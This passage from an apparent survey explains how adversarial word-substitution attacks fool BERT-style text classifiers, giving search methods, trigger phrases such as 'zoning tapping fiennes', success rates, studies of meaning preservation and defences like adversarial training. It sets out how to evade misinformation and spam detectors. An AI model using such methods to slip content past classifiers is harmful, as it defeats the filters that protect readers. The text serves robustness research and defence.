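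The same kind of step on a word's vector usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason image attacks do not transfer directly to text. Attackers can still use gradients to decide which swap to try. HotFlip, one of the white-box attacks that *destroR* (2025) describes, uses them to choose replacement characters and words. But a gradient predicts the effect of small changes to a vector, and the vectors of two words can be far apart, so the prediction may be wrong for a word swap.

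A reader can also see a changed word, whereas a slight change in an image's brightness may be invisible. The attacker therefore wants to change few words, but cannot try every possible combination of replacements. A 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has $51^{20}$ versions, or about $10^{34}$.

### How TextFooler searches

TextFooler, the black-box attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, first works out which words matter. It deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label $y$ falls:

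$$I(w_i) = p_y(x) - p_y(x \text{ without } w_i)$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's score also includes the new label's gain in probability. TextFooler then sorts the words by this score and removes function words such as "the" from the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler looks up to 50 close neighbours in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It rejects candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by comparing sentence vectors from a separate network. It then tries each remaining candidate on the classifier. If any of them change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next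 word.

The table shows how an attack might alter this invented review: "The plot is slow, but the acting is splendid and the ending touching."

| Stage | Edit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.97 |
| Ranking | delete "splendid" | 0.80 |
| | delete "touching" | 0.88 |
| | delete "slow" | 0.99 |
| First replacement | "splendid" → "superb" | 0.96 |
| | "splendid" → "magnificent" | 0.93 |
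| | "splendid" → "grand" | 0.74 |
| Second replacement, keeping "grand" | "touching" → "moving" | 0.68 |
| | "touching" → "poignant" | 0.57 |
| | "touching" → "affecting" | 0.42 |

The attack ends with "The plot is slow, but the acting is grand and the ending affecting", which the classifier labels negative. The attack takes 20 queries: one for the original, 13 for the deletions (the table leaves out ten of them) and six for the replacements. The part-of-speech check would have rejected "splendidly" without using a query.

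### BERT's accuracy under attack

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on seven datasets and attacked 1,000 test examples from each. MR contains sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and the fake-news dataset contains whole articles. On SNLI and MNLI, TextFooler changed only the second sentence of each pair. The success rate in the last column is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

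| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7% | 166 | 87% |
| IMDb | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 | 85% |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9% | 827 | 93% |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0% | 357 | 87% |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7% | 4,403 | 80% |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5% | 60 | 96% |
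| MNLI | 11 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2% | 78 | 89% |

An accuracy of 11.5% on a two-label task is far worse than guessing. This happens because the search turns right answers into wrong ones and leaves existing mistakes alone.

The percentages of words changed correspond to about three words in an MR sentence, nine in a news item and 13 in an IMDb review. Some papers calculate the success rate differently. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of all test inputs, including those the classifier already got wrong. Calculated that way, the MR success rate would be 74.5% instead of 87%.

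BERT resisted the attack somewhat better than older networks. On IMDb, TextFooler cut a convolutional network's accuracy to 0.0% and an LSTM's to 0.3%, with about half as many queries as it needed against BERT. BERT scored comparatively high on fake news because, as Jin and colleagues found, it was easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier but much harder to make a fake one look real.

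They also asked people to judge 100 attacked MR sentences and 100 attacked SNLI pairs. The MR sentences came from attacks on the LSTM, so only the SNLI results concern BERT. Two native English speakers judged each item.

| Measure | MR (attack on the LSTM) | SNLI (attack on BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals, out of 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the edited texts, out of 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
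| Same label for original and edited text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

On these figures most of the edits are genuine adversarial examples, though later researchers have disputed how well TextFooler preserves meaning.

### Other kinds of edit

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) groups attacks by whether they change characters or single words, insert or delete words, or paraphrase the whole sentence. The next table shows the main kinds applied to an invented sentence, "The ending is wonderful".

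| Attack | Source of the edit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | a dictionary of synonyms | The ending is marvellous |
| BERT-Attack, BAE | words that a language model predicts | The ending is great |
| DeepWordBug | altered characters | The ending is wodnerful |
| Universal triggers | a fixed phrase added to every text | zoning tapping fiennes The ending is wonderful |

PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, that does not occur in training texts with the correct label. It differs from TextFooler mainly in the order in which it replaces words. TextFooler ranks a word by how much the classifier depends on it, even if the word has no useful synonym. PWWS first finds the best synonym for every word, then ranks the words by the drop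 in probability that the synonym causes, multiplied by a weight for the word's importance.

With this ordering, PWWS lowered an LSTM's accuracy on IMDb from 84.9% to 2.0% while changing 3.4% of the words. Choosing synonyms at random lowered accuracy only to 37.8% and changed 17.8% of the words. Ren and colleagues did not test BERT.

A synonym list ignores context, so it may give "broke" for "poor" in a sentence about poor service. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) took replacements from BERT itself, which is pretrained to predict words from their context. They left the original word in place during prediction, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT can also predict "bad" as a replacement for "good", so they filtered out antonyms in sentiment tasks.

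On IMDb, BERT-Attack reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, while changing fewer words (4.4% against 6.1%) and using fewer queries (454 against 1,134). In one review, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" was enough to turn the label negative. TextFooler did better on SNLI's second sentences, reducing accuracy to 4.0% compared with BERT-Attack's 7.4%, perhaps because eight-word sentences give BERT-Attack's language model little context.

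*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masked words to replace them and also inserted new words next to them. BERT's accuracy on MR was 44.1% after replacements, 32.1% after insertions, and 19.2% when both were used at each position. One successful edit turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, even though the edit added two favourable words.

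In the same experiments, TextFooler left BERT at 30.7% accuracy on MR, nearly three times the figure that Jin and colleagues reported. Garg and Ramakrishnan required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, and a stricter limit is the most likely reason for the difference. Accuracy after an attack therefore depends on the attack's rules as much as on the classifier.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, which misspells the most important words. It reduced LSTM accuracy by 68% on average. BERT's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar spelling into fragments, which may carry little of the original word's meaning. People can usually still read the word, but they notice the error, and Ren and colleagues point out that a spell checker can easily undo common misspellings.

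An added phrase needs no search at the moment of use. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to find a short string that works on as many texts as possible. Starting from a repeated word such as "the", they replaced each word, with vector $e$, by the one whose vector $e'$ gives the lowest value of

$$(e' - e)^{\top}\,\nabla_e L$$

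Here $L$ is the average loss for the label the attacker wants, so a negative value predicts that the swap will make this label more likely. After many rounds, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this string to the front of positive film reviews cut an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. These results show how added phrases work, but they don't measure BERT's vulnerability to them because Wallace and colleagues did not attack BERT.

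### Why shortcuts help the search

Wallace and colleagues also attacked three SNLI classifiers by putting one word in front of the second sentence. "Nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment examples from about 90% to below 1% for all three, although the search had used only two of them. It is also the word that SNLI's statistics associate most strongly with contradiction. Choosing a word from those statistics, with no search at all, worked almost as well: "no" left one classifier 2.3% accurate on entailments. A person who knows the training data's shortcuts can therefore attack a classifier without querying it. (In some sentences "no" really does reverse the meaning, so part of this drop may be legitimate.)

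In the other direction, even the best triggers for contradiction examples lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the model's shortcut for predicting "entailment" is word overlap, which adding a fixed word cannot increase.

An attacker needs to replace fewer words when a classifier relies on a shortcut. If the classifier's decision depends on two words out of 200, replacing those two may be enough. Jin and colleagues tested how much the choice of words matters by changing the same share of words at random. BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% when the attack targeted important words.

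However, dependence on a few words explains only part of the vulnerability. Li and colleagues also ran their attack on MNLI in reverse order, starting with the least important words. BERT's accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, compared with 7.9% in the normal order. The reversed attack changed 15.0% of the words, while the normal one changed 8.8%. Targeting the most important words first reduces the number of changes needed, but an attack that may change more words can do much of the damage without it.

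*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* offers a possible reason. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) considers words that are equally common in both classes and so carry no information about the label. A classifier trained on a finite sample will still lean slightly one way or the other on many of them. Suppose the correct class leads by some margin and the attacker may make $T$ swaps. The attack succeeds if $T$ of the neutral words each have a synonym that reduces the lead by more than one $T$-th of the margin. With $m$ neutral words, each having such a synonym with probability $q$, the chance of finding enough of them is

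$$\sum_{t=T}^{m} \binom{m}{t}\, q^{t} (1-q)^{m-t}$$

For five swaps and $q = 0.3$, the formula gives 76% with 20 neutral words and 99.7% with 40. BERT does not simply add up a score for each word, so the formula is only a rough guide to its behaviour. But it fits the result with the reversed ranking, and it shows how harmless-looking swaps can together change the label.

Shortcuts may also explain why some edits work on more than one classifier. Jin and colleagues found that BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the edited IMDb reviews that had fooled an LSTM, but only 59.3% of the edited SNLI pairs that had fooled ESIM. Classifiers trained on SNLI probably share more shortcuts than sentiment classifiers do. Another explanation is that more of the SNLI edits changed the true label, as the human judgements suggest, in which case BERT was right to change its answer.

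### Why confidence scores help the search

None of the first three replacements in the invented review changes the label. An attacker who saw only "positive" each time could not tell which one to keep. With access to the probabilities, the attacker can see that "grand" removes much of the classifier's confidence, then keep that change and try replacing other words.

This feedback makes an otherwise infeasible search short. For a sentence of 20 words with 50 candidates each, TextFooler needs at most 1 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,021 queries, because it settles one word before moving to the next. In practice, its filters and early stopping reduced the average on MR to 166 queries. Although the input is made of separate words, the classifier's output is continuous, so the attack can choose the changes that most lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

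Hummel and colleagues' second experiment tested edits made without such feedback. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect spam text messages, reaching 98.75% accuracy, and then applied a fixed series of changes: digits in place of letters ("netw0rk"), extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None of the few spam messages they display changed from spam to legitimate, and the classifier caught one that it had missed before the edits. These results don't establish that the classifier is robust, because the messages were few and nobody had chosen the edits for their effect on it.

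Hiding a classifier's confidence scores makes adversarial word changes harder to find, but still possible, because attacks such as TextHoaxer and TextHacker (both 2022) use only the predicted label.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

TextFooler never reconsiders a replacement, so an early choice can lead to a poor result. BeamAttack instead keeps several partly edited versions of a text at once. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended BeamAttack and tested it on five benchmark tasks in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. At each step, the attack creates new versions from those it has kept, either by using replacements from a language model or by deleting a word, then keeps the ones that most lower confidence in the original label. Once it has enough successful versions, it picks the one most similar to the original text.

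The table gives the percentage of texts whose label each attack changed. The RoBERTa classifier had already gone through adversarial training.

| Task | BERT, DeepWordBug | BERT, BERT-Attack | BERT, BeamAttack | RoBERTa, BERT-Attack | RoBERTa, BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 29 | 96 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Propaganda | 36 | 70 | 98 | 32 | 97 |
| Fact-checking | 53 | 77 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
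| Rumours on Twitter | 23 | 44 | 80 | 41 | 87 |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 39 | 74 | 98 | 68 | 100 |

Misspellings were the weakest attack on BERT in every task. BeamAttack was the strongest, and most of its successes needed only one changed word. But it needed far more queries, about 10,600 per text on the rumour task with BERT, compared with 774 for BERT-Attack. Some of those queries improve the edits without raising the success rate. In a trial on 30 propaganda texts, keeping 20 versions of a text at a time was enough to change every label. Keeping 100 took twelve times as many queries but produced edited texts that were closer to the originals.

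These rates measure changed predictions, and many of the edits would not qualify as adversarial examples. In a sample taken nearly all from attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task, human judges found that only 7% of the edits kept the original meaning. One edit changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "stopped being pants".

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, an attack that uses evolutionary search. It starts with a population of edited texts, each with up to five words replaced. To create the next generation, it combines pairs of texts, favouring those closest to changing the label, and alters another word at random. It chooses new words whose vectors suit the four words on either side. Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, which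 uses gradients to choose the words to replace. These are their results for BERT.

| Attack | MR: accuracy | MR: words changed | MR: queries | AG News: accuracy | AG News: words changed | AG News: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | – | – | 95.1 | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8 | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9 | 7.7% | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5 | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6 | 7.3% | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5 | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2 | 12.3% | 218 |

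GAversary did the most damage on both datasets, but it also changed the most words and has no check on part of speech or sentence similarity. The comparison therefore doesn't show that evolutionary search works better under the same limits.

In these recent tests, BERT looks fairly robust on AG News, with an accuracy of 73.2% after the strongest of the three attacks. In 2019, TextFooler reduced a similar BERT's accuracy to 12.5% on the same dataset, though it changed 22% of the words. A failed attack shows only that one search, within its own limits, found no change that fooled the classifier. The recent tests cover only BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, so they don't directly measure DeBERTaV3 or ModernBERT.

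## Whether the attacks preserve meaning

An attack counts as successful when the classifier's prediction changes, but the edit may have changed the correct label too. In a language inference example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence is about a kid running, so the second sentence, "a kid is running", follows from it. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct label to neutral, because the kid could be a boy. A classifier that switches from entailment to neutral is right, but the switch still adds to the attack's success rate.

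An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. "The soup was wonderful" and "The salad was wonderful" mean different things, but both are positive, so a classifier that labels only one of them positive has made a mistake. Estimates of how many attacks are valid therefore depend heavily on whether the edit must preserve the meaning or only the label. Some researchers use the first standard and argue that most successful attacks are invalid because their edits change the text's meaning.

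### Ratings of single replacements

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested four word-replacement attacks on BERT in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset.

For each attack, Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 replacements, each within an 11-word stretch of text with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated how far they agreed that each change preserved the fragment's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the five scores. The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate of how many successful attacks preserve meaning throughout.

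| Attack | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 | Valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% | 90% | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65% | 92% | 2.70 | 13% | just under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79% | 93% | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14% | 32% | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

Workers gave PWWS's replacements a score of 3.83 when they saw only pairs of words and 2.70 when they saw the words in context. The score was probably lower in context because many of the dictionary synonyms PWWS uses match a different sense of the original word from the one in the text. BERT-Attack and BAE take their replacements from a language model, and these may fit the sentence without meaning the same thing as the original word.

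BAE had the lowest ratings even though it sets the strictest limit of the four on sentence similarity. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an edit preserves meaning. Researchers still use such scores to judge new attacks, as Singh and colleagues did for GAversary in 2026.

### From single replacements to whole attacks

Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it reaches the threshold. If $p$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $f_i$ is the share of successful attacks that make $i$ replacements, their estimate is

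$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i f_i\, p^i$$

For TextFooler, $p$ is 0.24. An attack with one replacement is therefore valid 24% of the time, one with two replacements 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% of the time, and one with three only 1.4% of the time. Most of its attacks need at least three. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training texts, only 11% of the successful edits on AG News and 26% of those on Yelp changed one or two words. This explains how only about 4% of TextFooler's attacks can be valid when 24% of its replacements are acceptable.

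The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is, if anything, too generous. They expect readers to be less tolerant of a text with several changes. They also note that most of the attacks choose the final replacement for its similarity to the original, so the earlier ones must be worse than average. For example, if two replacements have a 10% and a 38% chance of being acceptable, the average is 24%, but the chance that both are acceptable is 3.8%, compared with 5.8% if each had the average chance.

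Differences between texts could instead make the estimate too low. Suppose 48% of replacements are acceptable in half of the texts and none are in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of attacks with two replacements are now valid, twice as many as before. If the replacements in each text were either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. The 4% is therefore rough, but even in this extreme case about three-quarters of TextFooler's attacks would fail the test. The 24% also has a margin of error of about eight points, because only 100 replacements were rated.

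Raising the threshold from "somewhat agree" to "agree", a score of 6, halves the share of acceptable replacements to 12%. TextFooler's replacements scored 3.47 on average, below the neutral score of 4, so workers tended to reject them.

Some workers may have rated carelessly. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves meaning. Hauser and colleagues then clarified the instructions and rejected workers who failed such test pairs. Random answers pull an average towards 4, so any remaining careless workers would have pushed some good replacements below the threshold.

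### How the question changes the answer

Jin and colleagues' judges had rated TextFooler's edits much more favourably, but they judged similarity, labelling each edited text as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* argues that people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by only a few words. Its own raters, asked whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of reviews, gave an average score of 3.28 out of 5, close to "not sure". One edit turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

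How the text is displayed probably also matters. A person comparing two long reviews may miss the one word that reverses an opinion. If that word is highlighted in a short fragment, they will see it, but they may also reject a change that makes no difference to the review as a whole. The studies also used different texts and attacked different models, so the wording of the question can't explain the whole gap.

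Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers for film and business reviews. They showed 378 people a selection of original and edited texts of up to 50 words. Participants first labelled texts positive or negative without seeing the originals. Later they compared edited texts with their originals and rated how well the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

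| Texts | People gave the original label | Meaning preserved, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |

Texts edited by TextFooler kept their original sentiment almost as often as unedited texts did, although participants doubted that the edits preserved the meaning. Most of TextFooler's successful attacks on reviews therefore caused real classification errors. BAE's edits are much less convincing, since guessing would match the original label half the time.

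The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label, although meaning was preserved less well when more words were changed. A review often contains several clues to its sentiment, so readers can still recognise it after a few poor synonyms. In inference, a poor synonym is more likely to change the label, as the example of the kid and the girl shows.

Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts, compared with 21% of the unedited ones. Such suspicion is a serious problem for someone trying to get fake news past both a filter and its readers, but it matters less to a developer looking for the classifier's mistakes.

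### Stricter limits on similarity

Hauser and colleagues' 4% applies only to the edits that TextFooler finds. It doesn't measure how many texts are vulnerable to a meaning-preserving edit, because TextFooler stops at the first word whose replacement changes the label, even if a different edit would have kept the meaning better. A more direct test of the classifier allows only edits that people are likely to accept as preserving the meaning, and measures how often the search still finds one that changes the label.

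*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used human ratings to set such limits. It raised the minimum similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. On the three review datasets, the average rating for preserving meaning rose to about 4 out of 5 ("agree"). The table shows the success rates against BERT.

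| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits | Stricter limits without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Removing only the sentence limit gave success rates of 23% to 45%, and removing only the grammar checker changed them by less than two points.

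A more thorough search hardly helped. On MR, a genetic algorithm with the same limits succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, although it used over 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. Few texts seem vulnerable to synonym changes this small, but some are. One review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT label it positive.

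Hauser and colleagues consider these limits too strict because they exclude many replacements that workers accepted. They also found that TextFooler's similarity check compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so the text can drift further from the original with every replacement. Comparing each version with the original, at about the same threshold, reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With a word similarity of at least 0.7 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, the rates were 12% on AG News and 25% on Yelp.

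People do not seem to be better than algorithms at finding valid edits. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people's word changes preserved the sentiment of reviews less well than algorithms' changes did, although people needed far fewer attempts.

### Requiring an unchanged label and an undetected edit

In their 2023 review of robustness tests, Gupta and colleagues proposed a stricter success rate. It counts an attack only if the classifier's prediction changes, the true label doesn't, and a separate detector fails to flag the edited text:

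$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[F(x') \neq y]\;\mathbf{1}[y' = y]\;\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ undetected}]$$

$C$ is the set of texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly, $x'$ is the edited version of $x$, and $y$ and $y'$ are the true labels before and after the edit. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Gupta and colleagues applied this measure to 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News, and used GPT-4 to judge the true labels of the edited texts. The detector was a BERT classifier trained to tell ordinary training examples from versions that TextFooler had edited. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI examples and 0.8% of ordinary AG News examples. In the largest drop they highlight, TextFooler's success rate on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6% against GPT-2 XL, a generative model fine-tuned as a classifier.

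Changed labels account for less than half of this drop. Averaged over 19 models, TextFooler changed the true label of about 40% of MNLI examples. If that also holds for GPT-2 XL, excluding those examples would still leave a success rate of at least 55%, and the detector must account for the rest of the drop. The detector had a large advantage, because it was trained on TextFooler's output and the attack was not designed to evade it. The 6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a valid edit fools the classifier alone, or of how well the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

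GPT-4's mistakes matter less on MNLI than on AG News. Gupta and colleagues estimate that it misjudged 10% to 20% of the labels. If it was equally likely to err in either direction, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate between 33% and 38%. On AG News, the measured rates for the different attacks ranged from 11% to 32%, and GPT-4's errors alone could account for the lowest.

### Vulnerability that remains after human checks

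In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) kept an edited text only if at least four of five crowdworkers agreed on its original label. After this check and their automatic filters, TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 fell from 95.4% to 9.0%. They conclude that around 90% of adversarial examples are invalid or ambiguous, but the automatic filters had removed most of those examples before the crowdworkers saw them. Those filters discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words or did not also fool two other models, and neither fault means that the true label changed.

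Their filtering figures also show what share of the examples that reached the workers passed. TextBugger misspells important words rather than replacing them.

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 37% | 22% |
| BERT-Attack | 48% | 20% |
| TextBugger | 78% | 65% |

Some unedited texts would fail this check too. Individual workers gave the correct label to 89% of unedited SST-2 sentences and 80% of unedited MNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, about 91% of the SST-2 sentences and 75% of the MNLI pairs would pass. Texts with TextBugger's misspellings passed only slightly less often, so the objection that attacks change meaning applies mainly to word replacements.

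The examples that survived still caused many errors. BERT and RoBERTa were bound to do badly on them, because Wang and colleagues had selected examples that fooled those two models. They did not use DeBERTa to select examples, but DeBERTa-large labelled only 65% of the surviving TextFooler examples correctly, compared with an average of about 93% on ordinary test data for the same tasks.

Changed meaning is still a problem for recent word-level attacks such as BeamAttack, but rewriting whole sentences can preserve meaning better. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a BERT fact-checker that compares a claim with a passage of evidence. Without any feedback from the fact-checker, two generative models, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1, rewrote 331 false claims that it had correctly rejected. A rewrite counted as valid only if it still made the original false claim. In one invalid rewrite,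 Mistral-7B replaced the wrong year for a film with the correct one, so the fact-checker's new answer was reasonable.

Excluding invalid rewrites reduced one of Mistral-7B's success rates from 90% to 15%, but GPT-4.1 still had a valid success rate of 52%. A program judged validity, and when two experts checked 400 rewrites, they found that about 19% of those the program had accepted were invalid. If the same share applies to GPT-4.1's successes, its valid rate would be about 42%. The rewrites could also add supporting detail, such as a mention of insider reports, so they change much more of the text than a synonym attack does.

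How vulnerable BERT is to synonym attacks depends on what an edit must preserve. Attacks limited to close synonyms succeed on about 5% to 15% of correctly classified texts, and somewhat looser limits raise this to as much as 25%. Far more attacks count as successful if an edit to a short review only has to preserve the sentiment. TextFooler fooled BERT on 87% of MR sentences, and people gave the original label to 86% of its edited reviews in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. These figures suggest that about three-quarters of the sentences BERT classified correctly are vulnerable to edits that preserve the sentiment.

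## Defences against adversarial text

A developer can train a classifier on attacked texts, average its predictions over altered copies of each input, prove that certain edits cannot change the predicted label, or screen inputs for signs of an attack. Several of these defences make BERT much harder to fool in published tests, but in most of those tests the developer knew in advance what kind of edit the attacker would use.

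### The cost of adversarial training

The adversarial training that Yi and colleagues used to improve generalisation searches over small shifts in the word vectors. As a defence against attacks, it can search over edited texts instead:

$$\min_\theta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \, \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \, \text{loss}_\theta(x', y_i)$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is the set of edited texts that the attacker may produce from $x_i$. The inner maximum is now the attacker's search.

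Gradient steps alone cannot carry out this search because the attacker chooses among separate words, so the developer has to run an attack such as TextFooler on the training texts. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) found that TextFooler took an average of 2.5 seconds per text on AG News and 8.7 seconds on IMDb. At that speed, attacking each of the 120,000 AG News training examples once would take about 83 hours. Hauser and colleagues completed two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in 19 minutes.

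The attacked texts also go out of date, because training on them changes the model's weights and a different edit may then do the most damage. The search for edits should therefore start again with every pass through the data.

### Adding attacked examples

The form of adversarial training that takes the least compute attacks each training text once, adds the results to the training set and fine-tunes as usual. Meng and colleagues compared this with generating new attacked texts for every batch, using a faster attack they developed. It uses gradients to find the most influential word, takes candidate replacements from BERT, and keeps the one that moves the text's summary vector furthest in the direction that raises the loss. The attack processes many texts in parallel and takes 0.44 seconds per AG News item. The table gives attack success rates against BERT on AG News.

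| Training | Meng and colleagues' attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 87.6% | 63.6% | 17.9% |
| Attacked texts made once | 55.3% | 59.4% | 42.0% | 16.5% |
| Attacked texts made for every batch | 20.7% | 25.1% | 26.1% | 10.7% |

Making new adversarial examples for every batch worked far better and did not reduce accuracy on unedited news (94.4%, against 94.2% after ordinary training). It also helped against three attacks that the classifier had not trained on, although all of them replace words too. The benefit was smaller on IMDb, probably because a long review gives an attacker more useful words to choose from. TextFooler's success rate there fell only from 99.0% to 75.3%.

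Hauser and colleagues repeated both versions of adversarial training. Making new examples for every batch took 160 hours on AG News, and TextFooler then succeeded 34.5% of the time. On Yelp, adding attacked texts made in advance did not help. TextFooler succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% after ordinary training. They suspect these texts were poor training data because so few changes had been enough to fool the original classifier. Many attacks also change a text's true label, which adds mislabelled examples to the training set.

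### Perturbing word vectors

Shifting the word vectors instead of replacing words turns the inner step back into a gradient calculation. The standard method takes $K$ steps, each in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the shift, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The operation $\Pi$ shortens the shift if it exceeds a fixed limit. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, whereas ordinary training needs only one of each per batch.

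*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) makes better use of those passes. A backward pass that calculates the gradient for the shift can also calculate the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all $K$ steps and then updates the weights once, so each update uses $K$ differently shifted versions of every example. It still takes $K$ times as many passes as ordinary training.

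FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues were trying to improve accuracy on ordinary text and did not test FreeLB against word replacement. They argue that their adversary is strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can produce vectors that match no word. This holds only if the permitted change to a word's vector is large enough to reach the vectors of its synonyms. If the limit is smaller, replacing a single word can move its vector further than any change used in training.

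The extra passes still discourage people from using the method. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a logical reasoning competition. On a base-size model, FreeLB scored the same as a penalty that keeps predictions consistent and needs less compute, so the team dropped FreeLB when it moved to the large version of mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder.

### Restricting the shifts to combinations of synonyms

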